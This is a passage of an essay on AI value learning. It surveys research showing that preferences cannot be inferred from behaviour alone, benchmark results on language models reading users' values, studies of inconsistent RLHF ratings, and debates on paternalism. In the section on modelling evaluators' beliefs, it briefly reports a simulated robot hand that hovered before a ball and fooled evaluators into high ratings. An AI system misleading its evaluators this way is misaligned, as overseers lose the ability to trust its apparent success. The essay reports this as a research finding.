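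Science may not be able to fill in that column. On Arbital, Christiano writes that cognitive science might one day produce an answer, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. Human decisions come from a tangle of processes shaped by evolution. Anyone looking for a principled account of what the brain is optimising will most likely arrive at something like reproductive success, rather than what the traveller wants from a holiday. Christiano also doubts that modelling how people fall short of rationality would be any easier than modelling human behaviour completely.

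### Three explanations of one answer

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a 2018 paper by Mindermann and Armstrong, supports Christiano's pessimism with a proof. It divides a person into two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains everything rational, biased or forgetful about the person. Her behaviour is p(R), a rule that gives an action for every situation. The learner knows this rule perfectly and has to infer p and R from it.

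Suppose a friend has told the traveller about her passport, and she now says Alaska. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain her answer:

| Planner | Reward for Alaska | Reward for Bali | Her answer | Trip with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Alaska | Alaska |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Alaska | Bali |
| Fixed: picks Alaska whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Alaska | Neither |

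An assistant that adopted the second explanation would book Bali, assuming that she wants to go there and always asks for the opposite of what she wants. Nothing she does can refute this assumption, because the anti-rational traveller behaves exactly like the rational one in every situation.

Mindermann and Armstrong show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Their one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the behaviour regardless of the reward.

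Her earlier answer, Bali, also fits several explanations. Most people would say that her wants stayed the same and that she had a false belief about her passport, which is part of the planner. Another explanation is that she is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever answer she gives, so no answer of hers is ever a mistake. Under this explanation, she was rewarded for saying Bali on Monday and for saying Alaska on Tuesday, after the friend's call.

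Researchers already knew of two other, less serious reasons why behaviour doesn't determine a reward function. First, doubling every reward changes no choices, which is harmless because the ranking stays the same. Second, two different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but a researcher can tell them apart by watching a rational person in others. Watching the traveller in more environments, however, would not distinguish between the explanations in the table.

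Hedging between the explanations still leaves a large loss. Suppose one trip is worth 1 to the traveller and the other −1, but the learner can't tell which is which. Booking the wrong one leaves her 2 worse off than booking the right one. The safest policy is to toss a coin, which leaves her 1 worse off on average, whichever trip is better. That is half the worst possible loss, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss. Mindermann and Armstrong borrow a proof that the same bound holds in general. Whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could incur. The learner can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the traveller's behaviour.

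They present their result as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Here, "what is" covers everything the traveller does and says.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

An anti-rational traveller sounds absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd theories that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Learners can use that preference to get around most theorems of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that it doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

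Running any planner and reward that fit the traveller reproduces her behaviour, and the instruction to run the planner on the reward takes hardly any code. So no explanation made of a planner and a reward can be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour. If that program has a million lines, every such explanation needs about a million.

The absurd explanations need little more than that. For the fixed planner, a programmer makes the million-line program ignore the reward and adds a reward of zero. For the traveller who is never wrong, the reward program runs the million lines and returns 1 if an action matches what she would do and 0 if it doesn't. The planner then picks the action with the highest reward. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) write out the extra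 code in about a dozen lines, so these explanations are about as short as an explanation can be.

A programmer can also reverse the sensible explanation by putting one minus sign in front of the traveller's reward and another inside her planner. The two signs cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer. A learner that favours simpler programs therefore has almost no basis for choosing between what she wants and the exact opposite.

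The two researchers argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation implies a figure for how much she lost by each choice. She lost 1 by saying Bali and nothing by saying Alaska, and she may have overpaid for her suitcase by some amount in between. In an explanation where she is never wrong, every figure is zero. If no short program can work out the real figures from her behaviour, the sensible explanation needs extra code to supply them.

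Their evidence is that these figures seem to depend on who draws them up. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle closely related to the lottery inconsistency in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Some changed their minds when researchers argued for one answer. Mindermann and Armstrong add that thinkers have looked for a simple method for thousands of years and failed. They call this indicative but not a proof. Their failure is fairly weak evidence, since nobody could search by computer for most of that time.

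The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. But the reversal only requires a language in which minus signs are short to write. That makes it the hardest part of the result to avoid by changing the language. It is also the most worrying part, because a learner that got the sign wrong would work against the traveller.

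### The short menu of mistakes

Practical systems avoid the absurd explanations by excluding them from the options. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers inferred simulated people's restaurant preferences. The learner chose among six planners, none of them anti-rational, and did fairly well. But some of its results left more than one explanation open, such as that an agent either chose very noisily or was naive about temptation.

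A learner can infer the wrong preferences when the true explanation for someone's behavior is not among those it considers. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who goes to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk.

In a small simulation, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a learner that assumed she was rational apart from random noise was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. Another learner had the same observations but allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, and it never became confident that she didn't care about it.

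Checking a model's predictions will not reliably reveal that it is wrong about what a person wants. Suppose a student does a dull task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys dull tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that includes her real goal could be right every day, but a small error about how she plans might bring it below 99%, and a developer who chose by accuracy would then pick the model that is wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as how she studies. They think the objection is reasonable but not safe to rely on, because simple models that ignored grammar for a long time predicted text better than models built on linguistic theory.

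### Asking which answers were mistakes

People can recognise some of their own mistakes. Once the traveller hears about her passport, she will say that Bali was the wrong answer. A developer could collect thousands of such statements and train a system to discount answers that people later call wrong.

In the essay *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong objects that using a database of labelled lies and half-truths is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". Someone who misleads others when he says "I am not racist" can also mislead them when he adds that he is telling the truth. If other people label his statements, the developer is using their biases to judge the speaker's.

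In the planner and reward framework, "Was Bali a mistake?" is another preference question, and "Yes" is another given answer, which Christiano's table already contains. The sensible explanation is that the traveller says yes because Bali was a mistake. The other explanation is that she is never wrong and says yes because saying yes has a reward of 1 at that moment. Asking her a third question, whether she was right to say yes, would not distinguish between the two. People also get such questions wrong in practice. Ellis and Huang's participants could not reliably tell which of two AI agents predicted them better.

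Even so, most people would learn a lot from the traveller's "yes", and they would be right to. They can because they add an assumption of their own. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a contestant at a spelling bee who has to spell "normative". He says "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot and looks at his feet. Everyone in the room concludes that he wanted to spell the word correctly. They assume that shame and regret reveal what a person wants and are not just more behaviour.

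This is a normative assumption, one that favours some explanations over others that predict the same behaviour. The audience could not have learned it from observing behaviour, however much they saw. One such assumption can settle many cases, because most episodes of embarrassment reveal something similar. But it has to remain an assumption about what shame is evidence of, because a system whose goal was the absence of shame could achieve it by keeping the contestant away from spelling bees.

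Armstrong thinks that defining human values as whatever machine learning extracts from a large collection of people's statements, and their statements about those statements, would be better than nothing but would probably fail badly in unusual cases. He would prefer that developers teach a system the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before letting it interpret people's answers. He admits that the labels for those emotions are human answers too. His proposal still relies on given answers but ranks some above others, and he offers no experiment to show that his ranking works better.

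### What makes a bias a bias

A developer might hope to avoid these judgements by starting from the biases that psychologists have catalogued. Anchoring looks like one of the safest to treat as a bias. In a well-known 2004 study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. Armstrong has never heard anyone argue that people really value a product more after hearing a high number.

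He then varies the experiment. Suppose a customer offers, say, $20 for a bottle of wine after hearing a low number and $30 after hearing a high one. In a second version, she hears no number, and the seller either insults or compliments her. Armstrong would bet that people pay more after a compliment, so suppose she offers $20 after the insult and $30 after the compliment. The third version is the same as the second, except that she knows the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

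The learner sees the same two prices each time. Armstrong would call the first pattern a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. If he is right, an assistant that shops for her should correct for the random number and look for a single price, though some psychologists doubt that she has one before she is asked. But it should respect both prices in the broadcast version, because she has good reason not to reward a man who humiliates her in public. The prices alone don't justify treating the two cases differently without a further judgement that random numbers don't matter to people and public humiliation does.

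Armstrong did not run the second and third versions. His argument survives this, because it depends only on how people would classify the results.

Logic can't replace the judgement. A rational person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and a learner can check for that. But someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch has not contradicted herself, because breakfast and lunch are different situations. The learner needs to know which differences between situations matter before it can apply the rule, and Armstrong concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter.

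A commenter on the essay applies the same reasoning to money pumps, which many people regard as conclusive proof of irrationality. In a money pump, a person accepts a series of trades that brings her back to where she started, with less money. She would be rational if she enjoyed the trading, just as people pay for other entertainment. Nobody believes this about most victims, and for good reason, but that reason comes from knowing what people tend to care about.

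### How people read each other

People regularly work out what others want from their behaviour, as the helper did who brought lemonade instead of orange juice, and the others often confirm that they got it right. The arguments above seem to imply that this is impossible.

Mindermann and Armstrong reply that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) describes these assumptions as an empathy machine that evolution built into everyone. People understand others by treating them as versions of themselves, and because this machinery varies little from person to person, their conclusions usually agree. The machinery also makes some complicated explanations feel simple. "Thor is angry" is an easy explanation of thunder for anyone who already understands anger, but for a system without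 that understanding, electromagnetism would be much simpler.

Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion from this, that a person's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world" but a stance that others take towards her. A superintelligent AI with every video feed, all of social science and perfect predictions of human behaviour could still conclude that humans are fully rational, and in his view it would not be wrong.

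He was answering a commenter called Veedrac, who had objected that the theorem compares abstract descriptions, not physical people. Veedrac argued that even if simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative in such descriptions, it might still distinguish a brain that competently pursues good outcomes from one that incompetently pursues bad ones.

Veedrac's objection has some merit, because the theorem treats behaviour as the only evidence. A good enough brain scan might show that the traveller pictured the beach when she said Bali and never thought about the check-in desk. That would fit a false belief much better than a hidden preference for check-in desks. But someone would still have to decide which process in her brain counts as wanting, and even a principled choice could turn out very badly, as Christiano's remark about reproductive success illustrates.

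Armstrong's stronger conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem either, because something can be real even if we need an assumption to find it. For example, computers have files, but nobody can find them by measuring voltages without already having some idea of what a file is. Developers don't need to settle this dispute, since on either view a system that lacks the human assumptions has to get them from somewhere.

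People's success at inferring what others want is also limited to the kinds of situations in which that ability developed. They are good at telling what a friend at the refrigerator wants, but they have no comparable record with people whose preferences a persuasive AI system has reshaped over months, which are among the cases where value learning matters most.

### Whether language models share the assumptions

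Language models learn from human writing, so they may have absorbed the human assumptions without anyone programming them in. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to this. In its example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. A good assistant would look for other doctors who explain things well, while a poor one would recommend only family doctors.

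The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user made between AI agents. In every choice, the option the user prefers combines a deep value with a surface feature. For example, the user might always pick an agent that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test question then swaps the surface features, so the model must predict whether this user would choose harm avoidance in informal language or justice in formal language. The score is the share of predictions that follow the deep value, and guessing would give 0.5.

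Nine models scored 0.30 on average across more than 100,000 trials, and all of them scored below 0.5. They tended to predict that the user cared about the formal language. Scores stayed between 0.30 and 0.31 regardless of the number of examples. The planner and reward framework would lead us to expect this, because both explanations fit every example perfectly, so forty examples can't distinguish them any better than five can.

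Larger models didn't do better either. In three of five comparisons between related models, the smaller one did better, though the differences were modest. When the team asked models to reason step by step, the average fell to 0.25, perhaps because they often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning. Explicitly telling models to follow the deep value raised the average only to 0.33.

The low score doesn't prove that the models misread anyone. Someone who has chosen formal language forty times may simply like formal language, and nothing else about these invented users makes the deep value the correct answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues assume that it is correct. They defend this assumption with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want, but concede that predicting the deep value isn't always reasonable. The benchmark's scoring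 therefore depends on a normative assumption, as would the scoring of any test of this kind.

Even when the models were explicitly told which assumption to use, they still mostly followed the surface features. When the team named the values behind the options in a separate check, the models accurately matched the values to the options, so their difficulty seems to lie in recognising which value explains a series of choices. People who knew which value a user preferred picked the matching option 91% of the time, but their task was easier than the models', so this figure doesn't show how people would do on the same test.

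A perfect correlation between values and surface features is also a worst case that real records would rarely match. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do much better. But a developer can't assume that training a system on human writing teaches it to interpret people as other people do.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

The most promising reply concerns mistakes of fact. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and evaluators watching on video thought it had succeeded and rated it highly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests treating those ratings as ratings of what the evaluators believed they saw. The system then correctly learns from them that people like it when the hand grasps the ball.

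Their method describes each outcome by its features. A person's rating adds up how much she likes each feature, weighted by how strongly she believes it is present. The true value uses the same likings, weighted by how strongly each feature really is present:

rating = sum of (believed strength × liking)

true value = sum of (actual strength × liking)

A learner that knows her ratings and her beliefs can solve the first equation for her likings and put them into the second.

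Suppose the trip to Bali has two possible features, a week on the beach and being refused boarding. The traveller thinks there is an 80% chance that her passport will come, and she rates the trip at 2.4, so 0.8 × beach + 0.2 × refusal = 2.4. This equation holds if her liking is 3 for the beach and 0 for refusal, but it also holds if her liking is 2 for the beach and 4 for refusal, which would mean she would rather be turned away.

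Now suppose she reads a worrying post about passport delays, lowers her estimate of the chance that her passport will arrive on time to 50%, and rates the trip at 1.5. The only values that fit both ratings are 3 if the passport is on time and 0 if it is late. Since it will be late, the true value of the trip is 0, less than the 1 that Alaska is worth. The learner has therefore reached the correct answer even though both ratings were too high.

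Lang and Forré prove that this works if the person's beliefs across all the questions vary in enough ways for the learner to reconstruct every outcome that can really occur from some combination of them. Otherwise, some ambiguity may remain, because a change in her likings could alter the true value of some outcome without changing any rating. The traveller's first rating left this kind of ambiguity, which the second removed.

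This is progress on the passport problem, and it is compatible with the no-free-lunch result. The method requires advance knowledge of which features matter to her and what she believes, as well as the assumption that she combines them sensibly. An anti-rational traveller with the opposite likings would give the same ratings. Lang and Forré make a normative assumption when they treat her false beliefs as mistakes and her likings as values, though few people would dispute it when the false belief is about a passport.

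They acknowledge that knowing exactly what an evaluator believes is unrealistic. They show that a rougher model of those beliefs is enough if it is rich enough to represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, which nobody had tested when they wrote. It would also help much less with the insulted customer, where the dispute is about which of her reactions count as mistakes, not about what she believes.

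### Uncertainty at every level

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, proposes that a learner should treat no feedback as final, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. He compares this to how children learn a language. A child hears slips and half-finished sentences, yet learns to speak correctly and may even correct her parents. Nobody can teach her all the rules, because nobody can state them all. According to his research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, what people do provides a lot of information about what is correct but doesn't settle it.

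A learner of this kind would treat "Bali" as uncertain evidence about what the traveller wants. If she adds that she answers badly when in a hurry, that is uncertain evidence about how to read her answers, and someone may later correct it too. People can give explicit feedback on only a few such levels. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* therefore requires the learner to apply what it learns at one level to the others. Otherwise, the higher levels would stay so uncertain that the learner could learn almost nothing at the levels below them.

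The learner must also be able to reinterpret old feedback, because people's biases are systematic. If it discovers on Friday that the passport office's web page was out of date, it should reinterpret Monday's answers. Demski sketched a design that could accept feedback at every level, but he thought its biggest flaw was probably that it couldn't reinterpret feedback.

It would clearly improve on a reward model that applies one fixed rule to every answer, but uncertainty can't supply a missing assumption. Suppose a learner gives equal odds to the sensible explanation of the traveller and to its exact reverse. Both explanations predict each of her answers equally well, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay equal however many answers she gives. Demski accepts that learning from uncertain evidence works only with the right starting beliefs. He thinks people could supply most of these, but not all,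 because they don't fully endorse their own reactions. If the learner starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the sensible explanation, her answers won't change those odds either. They are probably good enough for booking a holiday, but they came from the people who built the learner, not from the traveller's answers.

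## Answers that create a preference

Even a learner that shared every human assumption could find a preference only if one existed. The holiday question has a correct answer because the traveller wanted to avoid a wasted trip before anyone asked. But people also answer questions on which they had no prior preference. Some answers, such as a patient's consent to an operation, count because the person gave them.

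Getting an answer to a question doesn't show that the question has a correct answer. In *A short dialogue on comparability of values*, an online post, one speaker argues that a candlelit dinner and a sunset walk must be comparable in value because you can ask anyone to choose between them. The other replies that you can also ask people whether a mile is heavier than an hour. Someone given a button for each might well press one, even though neither has a weight.

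### How a question can make a preference

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering, from whatever the wording and setting bring to mind. The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), in which Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value (the average winnings over many plays). One bet in each pair was a likely win of a modest sum, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected values of these two bets are $3.95 and $3.94.

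In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone with a settled preference should ask more for the bet he picked. But when students had picked the likely win, they asked more for the long shot 83% of the time. When they had picked the long shot, they asked more for the likely win only 6% of the time.

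Indifference doesn't explain these reversals. The students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the ratings of those who had picked the likely win averaged about 3.1 whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

Carelessness doesn't explain it either. In another experiment, 14 students made every choice and named every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. The experimenter drew a random offer for each bet and bought it only if the offer at least matched the student's price, so a student could only lose money by naming a false price. These students still asked more for the long shot in 56% of the cases where they had picked the likely win, and asked more for the likely win in 11% of the cases where they had picked the long shot. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked a different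 group for the most they would pay for each bet, instead of a selling price, these rates were 51% and 27%.

They also checked whether random mistakes could produce the pattern. Suppose a student truly prefers the likely win with probability p, the same for choosing and for pricing, and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake. The frequencies of the four combinations of choice and price then determine p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.25, when p is one half. The three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, so no value of p fits. If p were one half, the closest possible value, the two kinds of contradiction should be equally common, and they clearly weren't.

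One student's record, which Lichtenstein and Slovic kept with a transcript of his interview, shows a preference reversal. Three times he chose a near-certain win of 400 points over a long shot at 1,600, but his final prices were 400 for the near-certain win and 550 for the long shot. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the bet he prefers, and buy that bet back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and own neither bet, and the same trades could then be repeated.

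The researchers explained such a money pump to students who had reversed their preferences. Of the 11 they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change any answer and insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by arguing that pricing and choosing are different mental tasks. Someone setting a price starts from the amount he could win and lowers it to allow for the odds, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. In the experiment with buying prices, the amounts people could win affected only their prices, and the amounts they could lose affected only their choices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also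 report reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

The account of pricing suggests that people price bets badly, which gives some support to the view that the prices are biased and the choices are correct. But it doesn't show that people choose well, since someone who compares two bets by their odds may be neglecting the prize.

All the students presumably preferred $5 to $4, and would have valued a near-certain $100 above either bet however they were asked. So the experiments don't show that the students had no preferences about money. The researchers had matched the bets so closely that the students' ranking depended mostly on how they were asked. A person may have firm preferences between options of very different value without having formed any between options of similar value.

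*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a model of decisions that helps to show which part of a preference is unformed. A person first evaluates each option by several standards, then weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The traveller might judge Bali by its warmth and Alaska by its glaciers. Her false belief about the passport distorts her evaluation, and one fact can correct it. But there may be no answer to how much warmth would make up for missing the glaciers until she has to give one.

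If someone can't say whether she prefers Alaska or the alternative, a learner might record a tie. That would be a mistake if adding a $20 voucher to the Alaska option left her just as torn, because the voucher would break a true tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, in which neither option is better and they aren't equally good. A reward function can't represent this gap because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

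### Ratings with nothing behind them

Unlike a person in a preferential gap, someone asked for a preference may have no considerations to weigh. Survey researchers use the term non-attitude for an answer given by someone who holds no view, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the phenomenon in 1964, after finding that people's answers to several political questions barely correlated with their own answers months earlier.

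In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to the ratings used to train AI systems. They argue that developers have worked hard on how to combine people's ratings but have rarely asked whether the ratings express preferences at all. They sort responses into four types by how much each reveals about a person's values.

To see how the types occur in practice, they searched PRISM, a widely used set of ratings of chatbot replies, for people who had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, a person's ratings of the same reply differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

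| Type of response | Signal about values | Example of one person's ratings | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | None | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Weak | A neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?": 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
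| Measurement artefact | None | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Strong, though the view may still be settling | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | 2% | Use it for training |

The neutral reply about Kanye could be read as balanced or evasive, and the rater probably noticed a different quality each time. No similar ambiguity could explain why the ratings of a greeting ranged over 90 points.

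The shares are weak evidence about ratings in general, because the researchers picked these 44 cases for being inconsistent. In a wider search, which also covered near-identical prompts, about a fifth of the pairs in PRISM differed by 15 points or more. The researchers assigned the types by judging whether the content gave anyone a basis for a preference, so their finding that every inconsistent rating of generic content was a non-attitude largely follows from how they defined the term.

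A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points about one time in six. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing.

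Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference. A simpler explanation is that the rater didn't realise the second request was dangerous. If so, the 0 is a wrong answer of the same kind as "Bali", and the remedy is to explain to the rater how reactors work. Two inconsistent answers can't both be right, but there may still be a correct answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency doesn't just average out. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 will automatically look consistent, which could account for part of the link between consistency and higher scores. A developer who filters out inconsistent raters might then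 be filtering out lenient ones. They leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

### Missing preferences and real disagreements

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a question about abortion, and 50 prefer each. A reward model trained on these answers would score the replies equally. The 50–50 split could mean that the raters firmly disagree, or that each of them chose more or less at random.

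When raters split on a question, asking them again a month later would help to show whether they firmly disagree or answered at random. If they firmly disagree, nearly all of them will repeat their answers, and the developer has to decide how to treat two groups with different values. If they answered at random, about half will switch. The developer then has no preferences to combine, and a personal reward model for each rater would be fitted to noise.

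Repeating the question is one of four consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. The others are rewording the question without changing its meaning, reordering the options, and comparing a person's answers to different questions about the same value. A developer could run these tests on a small sample of items, since repeating every item would be expensive.

These tests don't detect disagreements about what the question means. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical. Each has a stable preference about something different, so each will pass every consistency test. To find such disagreements, a developer has to ask raters how they understood the question, or check statistically whether the same item works differently in different groups of raters.

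When someone picks A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the person has a weak preference for A if they are weighing real considerations that strike them differently on different days. They reject that reading if the person picks A because it appeared first. The percentage is the same in both cases, so a developer has to vary the order of the options to tell which case it is. This is a response to a critic who could say that no new categories are necessary because a reward model can treat the 75% as a weak preference.

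Consistency is also a poor guide to correctness. The traveller usually said Bali however the question was worded, so she would have done well on tests of consistency. If she hears about her passport and says Alaska the following week, she will do badly on them, even though her answer has improved.

### Answers that count because someone gave them

Suppose a model can predict with 99% accuracy, from a patient's records and messages, whether she will agree to an operation. If it predicts that she will, a surgeon still can't operate until she says yes, because her answer is what gives permission. Similarly, a candidate is elected by votes, even if an opinion poll has accurately predicted the result.

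A choice of career is a less formal example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include acts of will, such as the intention to pursue a specific career, among people's reasons for acting. Suppose someone torn between nursing and teaching decides on nursing. Her decision gives her a reason to apply to nursing schools that she didn't have the day before. If a learner told her that she had really preferred teaching all along, it would be wrongly treating her decision as a report of a preference she already had.

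A learner that looks for the correct answer behind the given one may therefore be overruling the person entitled to decide. Economists have had a version of this argument for years. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, a method called preference purification. The purified preference is usually what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Irving and Askell define the right answer in much the same way.

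In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug wanted $7.12 to part with it. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to more than double its value, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues' main argument concerns Joe, who picks cream cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They imagine a SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could rank the two if there were a formula for turning these facts into a ranking, but nobody has shown that such a formula exists. If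 it doesn't, he still feels Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. Removing all of Joe's errors would then leave his choice just as dependent on which food is at the front.

If a perfectly rational person must rank every pair of options, as someone could insist, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. The cafeteria would learn nothing about what Joe wants from that ranking, because an imaginary person made it up.

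Infante and colleagues say that purifiers are looking for an inner rational agent, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They object that nobody has explained how this agent reasons, and that psychologists don't need such an agent to explain why people's choices vary.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that the search can succeed without any such agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health and appearance evidently matter more to him than sweets do. *"On the Econ within"* (2016) answers that Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of a mirror and not hungry. If he had been unable to afford the cake, he might have stood in the cafeteria regretting the fruit. Asking him which mood represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on his mood when asked.

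This is a strong reply to anyone who treats regret as proof of a mistake. It doesn't show that Joe has no settled preference, because it starts from the assumption that the facts leave cake and fruit unranked. Infante and colleagues claim only that there is no general reason to expect a hidden preference that stays the same in every context. Even that limited claim means the learner would have to show that Joe has such a preference before using it to correct him.

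### The charge of paternalism

A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate knowingly overrules a real wish. A planner who calls Joe's choice of cake a mistake appears to be doing something gentler, helping him get what he wants. Infante and colleagues argue that this appearance makes paternalism more palatable than it should be. If Joe has no hidden preference for fruit, the planner is acting on her own view of his health and attributing it to him.

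Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, the best-known defenders of such policies, point out that the cafeteria has to put something at the front. An AI assistant likewise has to list one holiday first. They are right that influence is unavoidable, but whoever arranges the options isn't necessarily carrying out the chooser's wishes. An assistant that lists Alaska first because it thinks Alaska is healthier should say so.

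Professionals sometimes have to act on inconsistent answers. A doctor, for example, may have to treat an unconscious patient whose replies to a survey about her treatment conflict. Infante and colleagues accept that the doctor may tidy the replies into a usable, consistent set, provided the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. Developers could likewise avoid claiming that a reward model reveals what people really want, since some of the consistency in its scores comes from the model and not from the people who answered.

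### What a chooser can still get wrong

A person can have the authority to answer and still be misinformed. A patient may agree to an operation because she thinks it is reversible, and a student may choose nursing after misreading the salary. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. For example, when suppliers sell identical electricity on complicated tariffs, people often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less.

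This reply covers false beliefs about the options and slips such as ticking the wrong box, but not how someone weighs what she correctly understands. A patient who knows the odds and refuses an operation hasn't made an error that a learner can correct, even if most people would accept the operation and she may later regret refusing.

Where the reply does apply, the right response is usually to tell the patient that the operation is irreversible and ask her again. She may say no once she knows, but that answer doesn't count as a refusal until she gives it. In the meantime, a surgeon who knows about her mistake can't rely on her yes. Missing information can invalidate a patient's consent, but election officials count the vote of someone who believed a false rumour, because otherwise officials would decide which voters were sufficiently informed. Voters' mistakes therefore have to be corrected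 before they vote.

### Norms in place of preferences

If people sometimes lack preferences, and a learner sometimes shouldn't correct the ones they have, a developer might choose a target other than preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that all stakeholders should negotiate those norms.

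One of their reasons is that preferences change in ways that more information can't settle. A person may take up an art to learn to enjoy it, or adapt to an oppressive situation until she no longer minds it. Her later preferences aren't better informed than her earlier ones, so the instruction to satisfy her informed preferences doesn't determine which to follow. A system that tries to satisfy her current preferences might also steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A norm can forbid this steering without settling what she really wants.

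Norms also help when a person has no preference. A travel assistant might have to check passports, disclose commissions and list equally suitable trips in random order. It could follow these rules with a traveller who has no idea where she wants to go.

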